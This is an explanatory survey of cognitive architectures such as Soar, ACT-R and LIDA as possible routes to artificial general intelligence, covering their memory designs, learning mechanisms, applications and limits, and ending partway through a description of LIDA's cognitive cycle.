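# Cognitive Architectures as a Route to Artificial General Intelligence

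## What cognitive architectures are and what they are meant to achieve

A cognitive architecture is a fixed design for a whole mind. It specifies which kinds of memory an agent has, how the agent decides what to do next and how it learns. Only the agent's knowledge changes from task to task. Psychologists build such designs to explain how people think. AI researchers often have a further aim, and some expect that one good design, given enough knowledge, will become an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an artificial system able to do, or learn to do, the broad range of cognitive tasks that people can. The two best-known examples are Soar, which dates from the early 1980s, and ACT-R, whose predecessors date from the late 1970s.

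### Architecture and knowledge

Langley, Laird and Rogers, in *Cognitive Architectures*, compare a cognitive architecture to the permanent parts of a building, such as its foundation, roof and rooms. In an agent, the permanent parts are the memory stores and the processes that work on them, while knowledge and beliefs can change, like furniture. An agent that moves from chess to booking flights gets new knowledge but keeps the same architecture. Designers disagree about what should be permanent. For example, one designer may build planning into the architecture, while another expects the agent to acquire it as knowledge.

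The term "architecture" comes from computing, where fixed hardware runs whatever program is loaded. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, applied it to people. On their account, a person's behaviour depends on the goal, the task, the person's knowledge and the architecture. If the architecture worked perfectly, an observer could predict behaviour from the other three alone. Its effects appear where it falls short, in slips of the tongue, memory errors and limits on speed. A psychologist wants a model to reproduce those shortfalls, but someone who only wants a capable machine has no obvious reason to.

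Newell and his co-authors also warned that architectures are extremely hard to compare, because each has its own complete framework and may divide up the world differently. They wrote that even a single architecture's effects on behaviour are hard to see, because the programs running on it hide them. This problem affects almost all the evidence in the field, since an agent's success at a task may come from the fixed design or from knowledge its builders wrote in for that task.

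Machine-learning researchers use "architecture" in a different but related sense. A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network produces the right outputs. The network's architecture is the number of layers of units and the pattern of connections between them. Like a cognitive architecture, it stays fixed while the system learns. But the designer of a cognitive architecture decides in advance which part stores facts and which holds the current goal, whereas in a neural network these roles are usually not assigned in advance, and training determines what each part does.

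A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. The prediction task may be broader than it sounds, because predicting text well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, as Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article from September 2026. Langley and colleagues, writing well before such models appeared, left neural networks out of their comparison because they knew of none with the breadth they expected of a cognitive architecture, a reason that no longer holds.

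### Memories and rules

Most cognitive architectures have a working memory and three long-term memories. When a cook makes an omelette, working memory holds the current situation and goal, such as that the pan is hot, the eggs are beaten and the cook wants to make breakfast. Procedural memory holds skills, such as how to fold the omelette. Semantic memory holds facts, such as that butter burns in an overheated pan. Episodic memory holds past events, such as last Sunday's omelette sticking to the pan. Not every architecture separates all of these. Soar held all its long-term knowledge as rules for many years before gaining separate stores for facts and events.

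These rules are production rules, if-then units of knowledge such as "if the goal is an omelette, the pan is hot and the eggs are beaten, then pour the eggs." A production system consists of many such rules and a working memory. In each cycle, it compares the rules' conditions with the contents of working memory, selects from the rules that match, and carries out their actions. The actions change working memory, so different rules match in the next cycle. Nobody specifies the order of the steps beforehand. If smoke appears, for example, a new item enters working memory and a different rule takes over.

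### Newell's complaint

Research on cognitive architectures grew out of a complaint about psychology. Allen Newell, a computer scientist and psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, commented on the papers at a symposium. He admired them but could not see how they fit together. His paper *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (Newell, 1973) listed 59 phenomena that experimenters were studying, such as the moon illusion and people's ability to recognise the number of dots in a small group at a glance. It also listed 24 either-or questions, such as whether the mind works serially or in parallel. Newell thought psychologists were treating science as a game of 20 questions, putting a series of yes-or-no questions to nature.

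He objected that the questions were never settled. His example was an experiment in which people hear one series of items in the left ear and another in the right. They find it easier to report one ear's series and then the other's than to report the items in pairs. Donald Broadbent offered an explanation in 1958, but hundreds of papers later researchers were still proposing new ones.

Newell gave several reasons for the muddle. People can do the same task by quite different methods, and an experimenter who does not know the method cannot interpret the result. Averaging across people can also mislead. If each person learns an item all at once but on a different trial, the average rises smoothly and looks like gradual learning. Theories of the time also tended to describe the mind's parts without its control structure, which determines which operation comes next. Newell cited an influential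 model of memory by Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin, which fitted data from several tasks precisely but needed a separate account of control for each. Finally, researchers carried forward only loose verbal summaries of earlier experiments, so a new result could overturn one conclusion without having to fit the rest.

He knew of one worked-out model of human control, the production system, which he and Herbert Simon had used in 1972 to analyse how people do logic, play chess and solve puzzles in which letters stand for digits. He suggested three ways forward. Psychologists could build models complete enough to carry out the experimental task. They could take a single complex task, such as chess, and explain all of it. Or they could write one program that could follow the instructions for many different experiments, and perhaps even take a standard intelligence test.

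The idea of a cognitive architecture grew out of that single program. Its appeal is that it constrains the theorist, who must set the speed of memory retrieval to fit one experiment and then use the same speed in all the others. This is a good argument, but it depends on the theorist's restraint. If the theorist writes new rules by hand for each experiment, those rules can compensate for errors in the fixed part, so the experiments never test it.

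In his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*, Newell called for theories of the whole of cognition, arguing that cognitive science had enough reliable findings and good enough tools to attempt them. *Précis of Unified theories of cognition* (Newell, 1992) summarises his own attempt, which used Soar to model typing, logical syllogisms, letter-and-digit puzzles, language and the way children come to understand a balance beam. Newell granted that these treatments varied in depth and adequacy. He offered Soar as an example, "not as the sole candidate", and wanted several rival theories. In the earlier paper he had half-jokingly picked 1992, his own retirement date, as the year by which psychology might have found the essential structure of the mind. In the 1992 summary he wrote that the field was not yet ready for a single theory.

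How much did he want a unified theory to cover? The 1989 chapter has ten requirements that could shape the human architecture:

- behave flexibly
- pursue goals rationally
- work in real time
- cope with a rich and detailed environment
- use symbols and abstractions
- use language
- learn from experience
- acquire abilities through development
- live autonomously in a social community
- have some sense of self

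Newell wrote this as a description of people, but it would serve nearly as well as a specification for AGI.

### What "AGI" means

The term "artificial general intelligence" came from a paper about arms races, Gubrud's (1997) *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that are usable in more or less any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to copy the brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace people in work ranging from running a mine to planning a battle.

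*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) credits Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and a co-author of the paper, with coining the term again, independently, in 2001 for a book that Ben Goertzel was editing. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, dates this to "2002 or so" and takes credit for spreading the term but not for inventing it. He and his co-editor, Cassio Pennachin, had been using the provisional title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. The book appeared in 2007 as *Artificial General Intelligence*. It defines an AGI as a system that has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, solves varied complex problems in varied contexts, and learns to solve problems that it did not know about when its makers created it.

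Later definitions focused more on results. METR's *AGI*, a short briefing from an organisation that evaluates AI models, collects several. OpenAI's 2018 charter speaks of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A 2023 framework from Google DeepMind has five levels, from "Emerging" to "Superhuman". Other definitions set an economic threshold, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in the world economy. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing a system with a broad sample of adults on ten cognitive faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. They deliberately ignore how the system works internally, so resembling a human mind does not improve an architecture's score.

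A system that stopped learning on the day of its release could be an AGI under OpenAI's definition but not under the one in Goertzel and Pennachin's book. When OpenAI released its model Astra on September 3, 2026, the company said that AGI may have arrived or be imminent, and Musser collected some reactions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, distinguishes how general a system is from how capable it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general, so on his view AGI arrived years ago. Joscha Bach, an early advocate of AGI, expects a truly intelligent system to learn from far less text and with far less computing power. He and Agüera y Arcas could agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about whether it is an AGI. Goertzel's objection is to the model's abilities. He uses Astra and finds that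 it speeds up his work, but he thinks it lacks a creative spark.

### Emotion and other minds

Neither Newell's ten requirements nor the ten faculties of Burnell and colleagues include emotion, though both lists have a social entry. Several architectures model emotion anyway, and three terms need to be distinguished.

An emotion is a state such as fear or pride that arises when something bears on what a creature cares about. It shifts attention, memory and readiness to act, and in people it usually comes with a feeling. Emotional intelligence is the ability to recognise, understand and manage one's own and other people's emotions. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and intentions to others and to predict what they will do. If Ann moves Ben's keys while he is out, a person with a theory of mind expects Ben to look in the old place, because he believes they are still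 there.

Having an emotion and recognising one are separate abilities, and either can occur without the other. Call-centre software can flag an angry voice without having any state that resembles anger, and a frightened baby could not name fear in anybody else. The two abilities are also different engineering tasks for the designer of an architecture. Giving an agent something like fear means adding an internal state that changes what the agent attends to and tries to do, while recognising fear means correctly inferring it from somebody's face, words or situation. An agent could do both well without anyone having settled whether it feels anything.

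### The field and its rival positions

The exact number of cognitive architectures is unknown, but Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) estimate around 300, at least a third of them active, in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*. They charted 195 from 17 surveys, catalogues and other sources. A handful, including ACT-R, Soar, CLARION, ICARUS, EPIC and LIDA, appeared in most of the sources, while most of the others had only brief mentions in the catalogues. They selected 84 for closer review, each with a working implementation, at least one practical application and several peer-reviewed publications.

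Few of these projects aim at AGI. Kotseruba and Tsotsos name seven that do so explicitly, among them Soar, ACT-R, LIDA and NARS. Others specialise, such as CELTS in emotion and MusiCog in music. The field's boundary is also loose. One earlier survey presented Cyc, a large knowledge database, as an AGI architecture, although Cyc is not claimed to have general intelligence. The numbers come from the January 2018 version of Kotseruba and Tsotsos's survey, so they leave out everything built since then around large language models.

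Researchers who want AGI now hold four main positions. Some would copy the human mind, because people are the only proven case of general intelligence and decades of experiments narrow down the design. Others would build a mind on different principles, since, as Gubrud saw, a general system need not follow the brain. The standard example is NARS, which is designed to reason with too little knowledge and time. A third group would leave the structure to training and expect a large enough network to form whatever organisation it needs. The fourth group puts a learned model inside a designed structure, surrounding a language model with memory, tools and a control loop, software that practitioners call a harness. Burnell and colleagues point out that, awkwardly, the intelligence credited to the model then depends on its harness.

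These camps disagree on three questions. The first is whether designed structure still adds anything as learned models improve, or whether each new model can do unaided what the previous one needed a harness to do. The second is whether reproducing human reaction times and mistakes is evidence that an architecture is general, or only that it resembles people on the tasks tested. The third is whether emotion and the understanding of other people need their own mechanisms, or whether a system that is competent enough at everything else will acquire them anyway.

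## Soar and ACT-R: general intelligence from a few fixed mechanisms

Soar and ACT-R both model the human mind, but not its individual brain cells. John Laird created Soar with Newell and Paul Rosenbloom. In *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, Laird (2022) explains the hypothesis behind Soar, that the mind has enough regularities above the level of neurons to capture how it functions. A programmer can understand a spreadsheet without knowing about the transistors underneath, and Laird expects something similar to hold for thought. Soar therefore contains no simulated neurons. Its fixed part is written in C and C++, but the theory doesn't depend on that choice.

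The fixed part is small, so breadth has to come from knowledge. John Anderson, the Carnegie Mellon psychologist who developed ACT-R, takes this idea furthest. In *ACT*, Anderson (1996) argues that intelligence is only the gathering and tuning of many small units of knowledge: "The whole is no more than the sum of its parts". His example is recursive programming, in which a programmer defines a procedure in terms of itself. The factorial of 5, for instance, is 5 times the factorial of 4. Many people find this mysterious, but Anderson's group wrote a simulation that used about 500 production rules to produce such programs in the way people do. Students learned each rule gradually, with practice, and tutoring software based on the same analysis tripled their rate of learning. Anderson mentions estimates that competence in mathematics takes thousands of rules and competence in a language takes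 tens of thousands.

If this is right, a general agent needs mechanisms that can use any kind of knowledge and a way to acquire that knowledge, but no special machinery for chess, planning or conversation. Work on Soar and ACT-R has made much more progress on the mechanisms than on acquiring the knowledge.

### Soar's decision cycle

Soar's basic unit of action is the operator, a possible next action such as adding two numbers, recalling a fact or driving a robot forward. A simple production system picks one matching rule and carries it out, but Soar uses some rules to propose operators, others to evaluate the proposals, and others to carry out the selected operator. All matching rules can fire at once because Soar only has to choose between operators.

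Soar runs through the same cycle again and again:

1. Input: new perceptions, and anything that has arrived from long-term memory, go into working memory.
2. Elaboration: rules fire in parallel waves. Some draw inferences, for example that an object within 8 inches is close enough to pick up. Others propose or evaluate operators. Whatever these rules add lasts only while their conditions hold, so a proposal to drive forward disappears when an obstacle comes into range. The phase ends when nothing more changes.
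3. Operator selection: a fixed procedure compares the evaluations and chooses one operator.
4. Application: rules for the chosen operator change working memory, perhaps by adding one to a count or creating a motor command. These changes stay after the rules stop matching.
5. Output: commands go to the motors, the long-term memories or the mental imagery system.

The evaluations take the form of preferences. A preference can mark one operator as better than another, as equal to it, as the best or worst available, or as unacceptable. It can also be a number that estimates future reward. Everything the agent knows about what is worth doing is in the rules that create preferences, so the selection procedure contains no knowledge of particular tasks such as chess or cooking.

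Laird describes a small demonstration of Soar's parts working together in an agent built by James Boggs. The agent is asked to imagine the word "WOW", turn it upside down, and say when it last saw the sister of the person it now names. Rules interpret the sentences using word meanings from semantic memory. A spatial-visual system for picture-like information forms the image, rotates it and identifies the word "MOM". Semantic memory supplies the mother's sister. Episodic memory, which stores a snapshot of the agent's situation after every decision, supplies the last time the aunt appeared. The agent solves this unusual puzzle with the same parts it uses for other tasks, without a module built for the purpose.

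### From an impasse to a new rule

Laird illustrates operators with a toy-block task in which the agent has to build a tower at a particular spot. One rule proposes moving a block onto the table whenever the block sits on another and has nothing on top of it, so three such blocks lead to three proposals. Another rule could reject any move that would take apart the tower.

If several proposals survive and no preference decides between them, Soar reaches an impasse. Impasses come in three main types:

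- No rule proposes an operator (a "state no-change").
- Rules propose several operators, but the preferences are insufficient or contradictory (a "tie" or "conflict").
- The same operator stays selected from one cycle to the next (an "operator no-change"). Usually the agent lacks the knowledge to carry it out. Sometimes the action just takes a while, and the agent waits.

When Soar gets stuck, it creates a substate, where many AI systems would choose at random or stop. A substate is a new workspace inside working memory that links back to the original situation. The whole decision cycle runs there too, so the agent can plan, search its memories or ask somebody for help. If it gets stuck again, Soar opens another substate below the first. Soar breaks large tasks into smaller ones in the same way. When the agent selects "move block" but has no rule that does this directly, it works out in a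 substate that it must pick the block up and put it down. Picking it up then breaks down into moving the arm and closing the gripper.

Laird's blocks example stops at the tie, but it can be extended. Suppose that blocks A, B and C each sit on another block, and that the tower next needs block D, which is under A. In the substate, the agent uses its knowledge of what moving a block does to simulate each move, and finds that only moving A uncovers D. It creates a preference for moving A, which ends the impasse and removes the substate, and then it moves A. The agent keeps track of the outside world throughout. If a person had taken B and C away while it was still deliberating, the proposals to move them would have disappeared and the impasse would have ended without further planning.

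Soar then learns from the episode automatically, by chunking. It traces the new preference back through the rules that produced it and collects the facts about the original situation on which they relied. The result depended on A being on top of D and on the tower needing D. It did not depend on A's colour. The relevant facts become the conditions of a new rule, with variables in place of the particular blocks, and the preference becomes its action. In English, the rule would be roughly:

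> If there is a proposal to unstack a block, and that block is on top of the one the tower needs next, then prefer that proposal.

When a similar situation comes up, this rule fires during elaboration and there is no impasse, so one parallel step replaces a series of deliberate ones. Chunking can produce every type of rule that Soar uses, including rules that propose operators and rules that carry them out. It requires that the reasoning in the substate would always give the same result, so Soar does not chunk decisions that depended on numeric preferences.

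This method is also limited because a learned rule only summarises reasoning the agent has just done. The rule makes the agent faster and lets it apply the conclusion to similar cases, but it does not let the agent reach conclusions that were beyond its existing knowledge. Those require new information from perception, memory or instruction.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, changes the agent's choices according to how they turn out. Some rules attach an expected reward to an operator. After the operator runs, Soar moves this estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted reward it expects from the next operator. Suppose the old estimate is 2, there is no immediate reward, and the next operator has an estimate of 10. If the agent discounts future reward to 90% and moves a tenth of the way each time, the new estimate is 2 + 0.1 × (9 − 2) = 2.7. Soar uses these estimates only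 when its other preferences leave a choice open. A robot can therefore have firm rules against collisions from the start and use trial and error only to find the quickest safe approach. Laird argues that this makes learning faster and less dangerous.

### ACT-R: buffers, activation and utility

ACT-R has tighter limits than Soar because Anderson and his colleagues want it to reproduce how long people take and the mistakes they make. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes it as a set of modules for seeing, moving the hands, remembering facts and keeping track of goals. Each module has a buffer that holds a single memory item, and the production rules can respond only to what is in the buffers. The visual module may process a whole scene and the memory module may search thousands of facts at once, but the rules have access to only one attended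 object and one recalled fact. In each cycle of about 50 milliseconds, ACT-R selects and carries out one matching rule.

In ACT-R, the goal buffer determines whether a person who sees the numbers 64 and 36 adds them, subtracts them or dials them on a phone. If the goal is to add, one rule requests the sum of 4 and 6 from memory. When the fact 4 + 6 = 10 reaches the retrieval buffer, another rule writes down 0 and notes the carry. The two rules together take 100 milliseconds. The rest of the time depends on how quickly the fact is retrieved, which depends on the fact's activation.

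The basic part of activation, called B, reflects how recently and how often the agent has used an item:

B = ln(t₁^−d + t₂^−d + …)

Here t₁, t₂ and so on are the times since each use, in seconds, and d is the rate of decay. Modellers normally set d to 0.5, so each use contributes one divided by the square root of its age. If nothing else affects activation, recall takes F × e^−B seconds, where F is a scaling constant called the latency factor.

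Suppose the agent has used the fact 4 + 6 = 10 twice, 10 seconds ago and 100 seconds ago, and F is 1. The recent use contributes 1/√10, or about 0.316, and the older one contributes 1/√100, or 0.1. The total is 0.416, so B is about −0.88 and recall takes about 2.4 seconds. If the agent had also used the fact 1 second ago, that use would contribute 1 and bring the total to 1.416. B would rise to about 0.35 and recall would take about 0.7 seconds. After another 100 seconds without using the fact, all three contributions would shrink and recall would take about 3.8 seconds.

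A latency factor of 1 keeps the arithmetic simple, but these times are longer than a realistic model would usually give. Items whose activation falls below a threshold are mostly not recalled. Anderson and colleagues found that the latency factor and the threshold vary together across models so that recall at the threshold takes about 0.35 seconds.

Each element of the current goal also adds activation to the memory items associated with it, but it adds less to each if it has many associations. In one experiment, people memorised sentences such as "A hippie was in the park". Some people and places appeared in one sentence and others in three. ACT-R gives each of the three content words a third of the weight and reduces a word's contribution, before weighting, by the natural logarithm of the number of facts attached to it. If both the person and the place appear in three sentences, activation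 drops by two thirds of ln 3, or about 0.73, which roughly doubles the predicted retrieval time. Participants were slower on such sentences, even after ten days of practice.

Anderson derives these formulas from the purpose of memory. An efficient memory would make an item available according to the odds that the person needs it now, and those odds depend on past use and present context. Lael Schooler checked the idea against headlines in the *New York Times*. Over the period he studied, the word "AIDS" had a 1.8% chance of appearing in a headline on a given day, but 75% if "virus" also appeared. The longer a word had been absent, the less likely it was to appear. The R in ACT-R stands for "rational" because of this style of argument.

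ACT-R chooses between rules by their utility, a number that it learns from reward. The original version computed utility from a rule's chance of success and the time it took. *Introduction to ACT R*, a set of course notes, gives the simpler current formula. When a reward R arrives, the utility U of every recently used rule changes to U + a × (R − Δt − U), where a is the learning rate and Δt is the time since the rule fired. For example, if a rule starts with a utility of 0, the learning rate is 0.2, and a reward of 10 always arrives 2 seconds after the rule fires, its utility rises to 1.6 after the first reward and 2.88 after the second, and eventually settles near 8. A rule that always fires 5 seconds before the same reward settles near 5, so the agent comes to favour the quicker rule. Because the choice includes some noise, the agent still uses the slower rule occasionally.

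ACT-R also forms new rules by merging two that fire in succession. In the addition example, the rule that requests 4 + 6 and the rule that uses the answer can become a single rule: when adding 4 and 6 in the units column, write 0 and carry 1. The new rule skips the retrieval. It starts with a low utility and replaces the original pair only after ACT-R has formed it many times.

### Where the designs differ

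Soar and ACT-R are close relatives. In a detailed comparison, Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, attributes most of the differences to their purposes. These are the main ones:

| | Soar | ACT-R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main purpose | Capable AI agents | Models of human behaviour |
| Working memory | No limit on the number of items | A fixed set of buffers with one item each |
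| Basic act | An operator, which draws on many rules | A single rule |
| When knowledge runs out | Impasse and substate | No automatic response; the modeller must supply rules for coping |
| New rules | Summarise the reasoning in a substate; usable at once | Merge two successive rules; take over after repetition |
| Facts and events | Separate semantic and episodic memories | One memory for both |

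Laird considers working memory perhaps the most fundamental difference between Soar and ACT-R. An ACT-R model has to keep storing intermediate results in long-term memory and fetching them back, which takes time, as it seems to for people. A Soar agent keeps them in working memory, which makes it easier to build a complicated agent but harder to explain why people forget.

Each team changes its design when it pursues the other's goal. ACT-R modellers working on practical problems often add task-specific buffers, for example to hold partly processed sentences. When Laird's group modelled human skill learning closely, it had to change Soar so that an agent must learn a rule several times before using it. Laird wonders whether a design could combine Soar's operators with a small working memory and one extra buffer for impasses. He leaves open whether such a design could still do the planning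 and reflection that Soar agents do in substates.

For anyone who wants AGI, the question is which human limits are worth copying. Soar's builders dropped the limit on working memory size but kept the limit of one operator at a time. Nobody has shown that this choice is right, but Soar agents work without the memory limit, which is some evidence that general intelligence does not require it.

### The Common Model of Cognition

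The overlap was large enough that in 2017 Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere, one of ACT-R's main developers, published it as a "standard model of the mind". They also drew on Sigma, an architecture that Rosenbloom built after his work on Soar. The result is now called the Common Model of Cognition. It is an abstract specification, not a program, and Laird describes its main commitments:

- Working memory sits at the centre and links perception, action, procedural memory and a declarative memory for facts and experiences.
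- These modules work in parallel, but procedural memory selects only one act at a time, about every 50 milliseconds in people, and declarative memory returns one item at a time.
- Numbers such as activation and utility influence what the agent recalls and chooses, but the agent cannot read or set them directly. A person can rehearse a phone number to make it easier to remember, for example, but cannot simply turn up its activation.
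- Planning, language and reflection have no modules of their own. They arise from long sequences of ordinary cycles.

The commitment about planning and language matters most for AGI. If it is correct, an agent with a properly built basic cycle already has the machinery for the higher abilities and needs only knowledge. But if people have specialised machinery for language, for example, an agent built to the Common Model may lack something that no amount of knowledge can replace.

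The model's creators present it as unfinished. The web page for the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *2017 Symposium* on the model invites researchers to disprove or improve parts of it, and says a topic may be missing only because researchers do not yet agree about it. The Soar project's *Publications* list includes proposals to extend the model to emotion (2024) and to metacognition, or reasoning about one's own thinking (2025).

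Bello and Bringsjord, in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, question the standard of evidence used to judge that the field has converged. Their doubt is reasonable, because the three architectures did not develop independently. Rosenbloom worked on two of them. Anderson borrowed the idea of production rules from Newell, Soar later took activation from ACT-R, and ACT-R took much of its treatment of perception and movement from another architecture, EPIC. Groups that borrow from each other will tend to agree whether or not they are right. But psychologists and AI engineers adopted these mechanisms for different reasons, and both groups kept them after decades of use. The Common Model is therefore a good summary of one successful tradition, but weaker evidence that every general intelligence must share its design.

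Chella, Frixione and Lieto (2017), in *Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind*, raise a more specific problem about concepts. People sometimes recognise a dog by its likeness to a typical dog and sometimes by its likeness to a particular dog they remember. Soar does not specify how an agent should reconcile the two. ACT-R allows either, but the modeller has to choose which. Chella and colleagues suggest adding a layer that represents concepts as regions of a geometric space, with a typical example at the centre of each region and distance as the measure of similarity. Such spaces are attractive partly because they can handle combinations like "pet fish", which are awkward because a typical pet fish resembles neither a typical pet nor a typical fish.

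### What people have built

The largest Soar systems simulated military pilots. TacAir-Soar (1992–1997) has more than 8,000 rules. In large training simulations, it flew all the tactical missions that US jets and propeller planes fly, and a sister system, RWA-Soar, did the same for helicopters. The simulated pilots flew without human control, changed their missions and chain of command as events required, and communicated in standard military language.

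Soar agents have also controlled more than 20 kinds of real robot, played the bluffing game Liar's Dice against users of a phone app, and defended simulated buildings against military trainees. Some ran for 30 days without interruption. Scale was once a serious worry because older rule-based systems slowed down as they gained knowledge. Soar agents have held millions of items in long-term memory, and in some cases tens of millions, while still making decisions within the roughly 50 milliseconds that real-time behaviour requires.

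ACT-R has been used mostly in psychology, and Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury (2019), in *ACT-R*, count over 1,100 publications. In one of their examples, Dario Salvucci gave ACT-R knowledge about driving and connected its simulated eyes and hands to a car simulator. He could then add knowledge about dialling a phone and use the combined model to predict how dialling affects driving. Because both tasks must share the same eyes and hands, and the fixed architecture applies only one rule at a time, the model predicts interference that nobody wrote into either set of knowledge.

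Rosie, which Laird's group has developed since 2011, is a more direct attempt at generality. It learns new tasks from a person who explains them in restricted English, and it usually generalises from a single lesson. It has learned more than 60 games and puzzles, including tic-tac-toe, Sudoku, solitaire and river-crossing puzzles. For each one it learns the goal, the legal moves, the ways to fail and any special vocabulary, such as what "captured" means in that game. On mobile robots and in simulation, it has learned to make deliveries, patrol a building, tidy rooms and raise the alarm if there is a fire.

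Impasses drive much of this learning. Mohan, Mininger and colleagues describe an early example in *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (posted online in 2025, though the work is considerably older). Their agent has a camera, a robot arm and some foam blocks, and it starts with almost no vocabulary. In one session, an instructor teaches it the verb "store". The agent does not know the word "orange", so it reaches an impasse and asks. It then asks what the goal of storing is, and the answer contains "in", which it does not know either. Once it has learned these words, the instructor takes it through the actions. Afterwards the agent recalls the episode and works out how the actions led to the goal, and chunking turns that reasoning into rules for carrying out the verb. The instructor does not have to keep track of what the agent knows, because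 the agent asks when something is missing.

### The knowledge problem

The obvious objection to these successes is that people supplied the knowledge. TacAir-Soar's builders wrote rules encoding what expert pilots know, and none of those rules would help it play tic-tac-toe. Chella and colleagues argue more generally that cognitive architectures usually run on small knowledge bases made for the task at hand, and that Soar agents have no general knowledge of the world.

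Defenders can answer that people need teaching too. Nobody thinks a child is less intelligent for having been taught long division, and the theory has only ever predicted competence *given* knowledge. Rosie makes this answer more convincing, since its instructor does not program it. But unlike Rosie, a child also learns an enormous amount that nobody sets out to teach.

Laird largely accepts the objection. After 40 years of work on Soar, he writes, it feels as though essential elements are still missing, and he has two theories about what is wrong. One is that researchers see a capability work on several tasks and conclude it will work on all of them. The other, which he feels most strongly, is that Soar cannot "bootstrap" itself from the architecture and a set of innate knowledge into a fully capable agent across many tasks. Rosie does not get very far without close human guidance, and in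 particular cannot form new abstract concepts or operators on its own.

This is partly because most of the learning mechanisms improve what an agent can already do. Chunking and ACT-R's rule merging compress existing reasoning, while reinforcement learning selects among actions that some rule has already proposed. Langley (2017), in *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures*, observes that the field has concentrated on learning procedures and has rarely studied how an agent acquires new categories and the relations between them. Soar has no built-in way to learn perceptual categories, and facts enter its semantic memory only when the agent deliberately stores them. ACT-R mostly does not learn to recognise new visual symbols.

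Langley also notes that traditional rules fire only if all their conditions match, so a system that uses them has trouble understanding a story that leaves things out. His example is a man who wants a raise and tells his boss that he knows where she went when she told her husband she was working late. Readers recognize this as blackmail at once, but only by assuming several things the story never mentions.

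More knowledge would certainly help, but it may not be enough. An agent can load existing databases such as WordNet, a large dictionary of word meanings, into Soar's semantic memory. Laird does not know whether Soar agents lack common sense because nobody has given them the right starting knowledge, or because Soar's memories and learning methods could not represent and acquire it. If only knowledge is missing, the original position still holds, though supplying that knowledge would be a very large job. But researchers have repeatedly had to add new memories and forms of learning to Soar since the 1980s, which suggests that the mechanisms are at least part of the problem and the design is incomplete.

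The most direct attempt at bootstrapping that Laird mentions is a project by Steven Jones called Instance-Based Means-Ends Analysis. The agent uses its episodic memories of past events, rather than an instructor, to learn what actions do. It stores this knowledge in semantic memory and turns it into operators by chunking. It can then plan by choosing actions that reduce the difference between the present situation and its goal. Another project, just starting in 2022, aimed to have a single Soar agent learn Atari video games far faster than neural networks that rely on reinforcement learning alone.

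Soar's list of publications gives little more than an outline of the work since then. It includes a 2022 dissertation by Jones on how agents understand events and a 2025 dissertation by Boggs, who led the Atari project, on combining visual and symbolic reasoning. A 2025 paper on how agents should respond to events their designers did not foresee is, judging by its title, still about "requirements". No title on the list refers to an agent that has bootstrapped itself in Laird's sense.

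The most active line of work takes knowledge from large language models. Since 2022, Laird and his colleagues James Kirk and Robert Wray have published papers on extracting knowledge from these models for task learning and on using them to specify problems, and another group has used them to write Soar rules. A Soar agent that learned this way would still depend on an outside source of knowledge, as Rosie does, but it could query a model trained on a great deal of text instead of waiting for a human teacher.

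## LIDA, CLARION and MicroPsi: minds organised around attention and drives

Soar and ACT-R are mostly theories of how an agent pursues a goal, and the goal usually comes from a person. Rosie, for instance, learns whichever game its instructor teaches. The designers of LIDA, CLARION and MicroPsi think a general mind also needs motives of its own. A traveller stranded in a strange town has no instructor, but hunger, curiosity and loneliness soon supply goals. They also affect what the traveller notices, as when hunger makes a lit restaurant stand out from a row of dark shops.

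The designers of LIDA, CLARION and MicroPsi hold that a general agent needs concerns of its own and a narrow focus of attention that those concerns help to direct. Stan Franklin, the University of Memphis computer scientist who led the work on LIDA, argued from the definition of a mind. *A LIDA Cognitive Model Tutorial*, by Franklin, Madl and colleagues, defines a mind as the control structure of an autonomous agent, whose main job is to keep answering the question "What do I do next?" Joscha Bach, who created MicroPsi, argues from human behaviour. He says people juggle bodily, intellectual and social needs rather than maximise a single reward, and he expects a fully autonomous agent in a complex environment to need a similar set.

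How much this matters for AGI depends on the definition. A system could outperform people at most valuable work while taking every goal from its users. The argument is more persuasive for an agent that has to run for months without instructions, because no one can list in advance everything it should care about.

### LIDA and the global workspace

LIDA is an attempt to turn global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, into a working design. In Baars and Franklin's (2003) account of the theory, the brain is a collection of specialised networks that work mostly unconsciously. Consciousness is associated with a small, short-lived memory whose contents reach all the networks at once. Baars compares it to a bright spot on the stage of a dark theatre, with the networks as the audience.

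Franklin, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2007) explain in *LIDA* that a mind with many parallel processes limits itself to broadcasting one item at a time because simultaneous broadcasts would overwrite one another. Each broadcast can recruit any process in the system, including some that have never worked together. This is attractive for AGI because the designer does not have to predict which knowledge a new situation will require. Soar gets a similar benefit by letting every rule see all of working memory, but in LIDA items first compete to be broadcast to the rest of the system.

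Suppose that a LIDA agent controls a delivery robot. The robot is crossing a yard with a parcel and a low battery when a truck starts to reverse towards it. One cognitive cycle would go roughly like this:

1. Perception: feature detectors respond to the movement and the beeping. They activate items in perceptual memory for "truck" and "approaching", which in turn activate an item for fear.
2. Understanding: these items enter a workspace and bring back related memories, such as a pallet that a truck crushed last week. Small independent programs called codelets assemble all this into a model of the current situation.
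3. Competition: attention codelets search the model, each for its own kind of content, and bundle what they find into coalitions. One coalition contains the truck and the fear, another the charging post and the low battery, and a third the parcel's address. The coalition with the highest activation wins.
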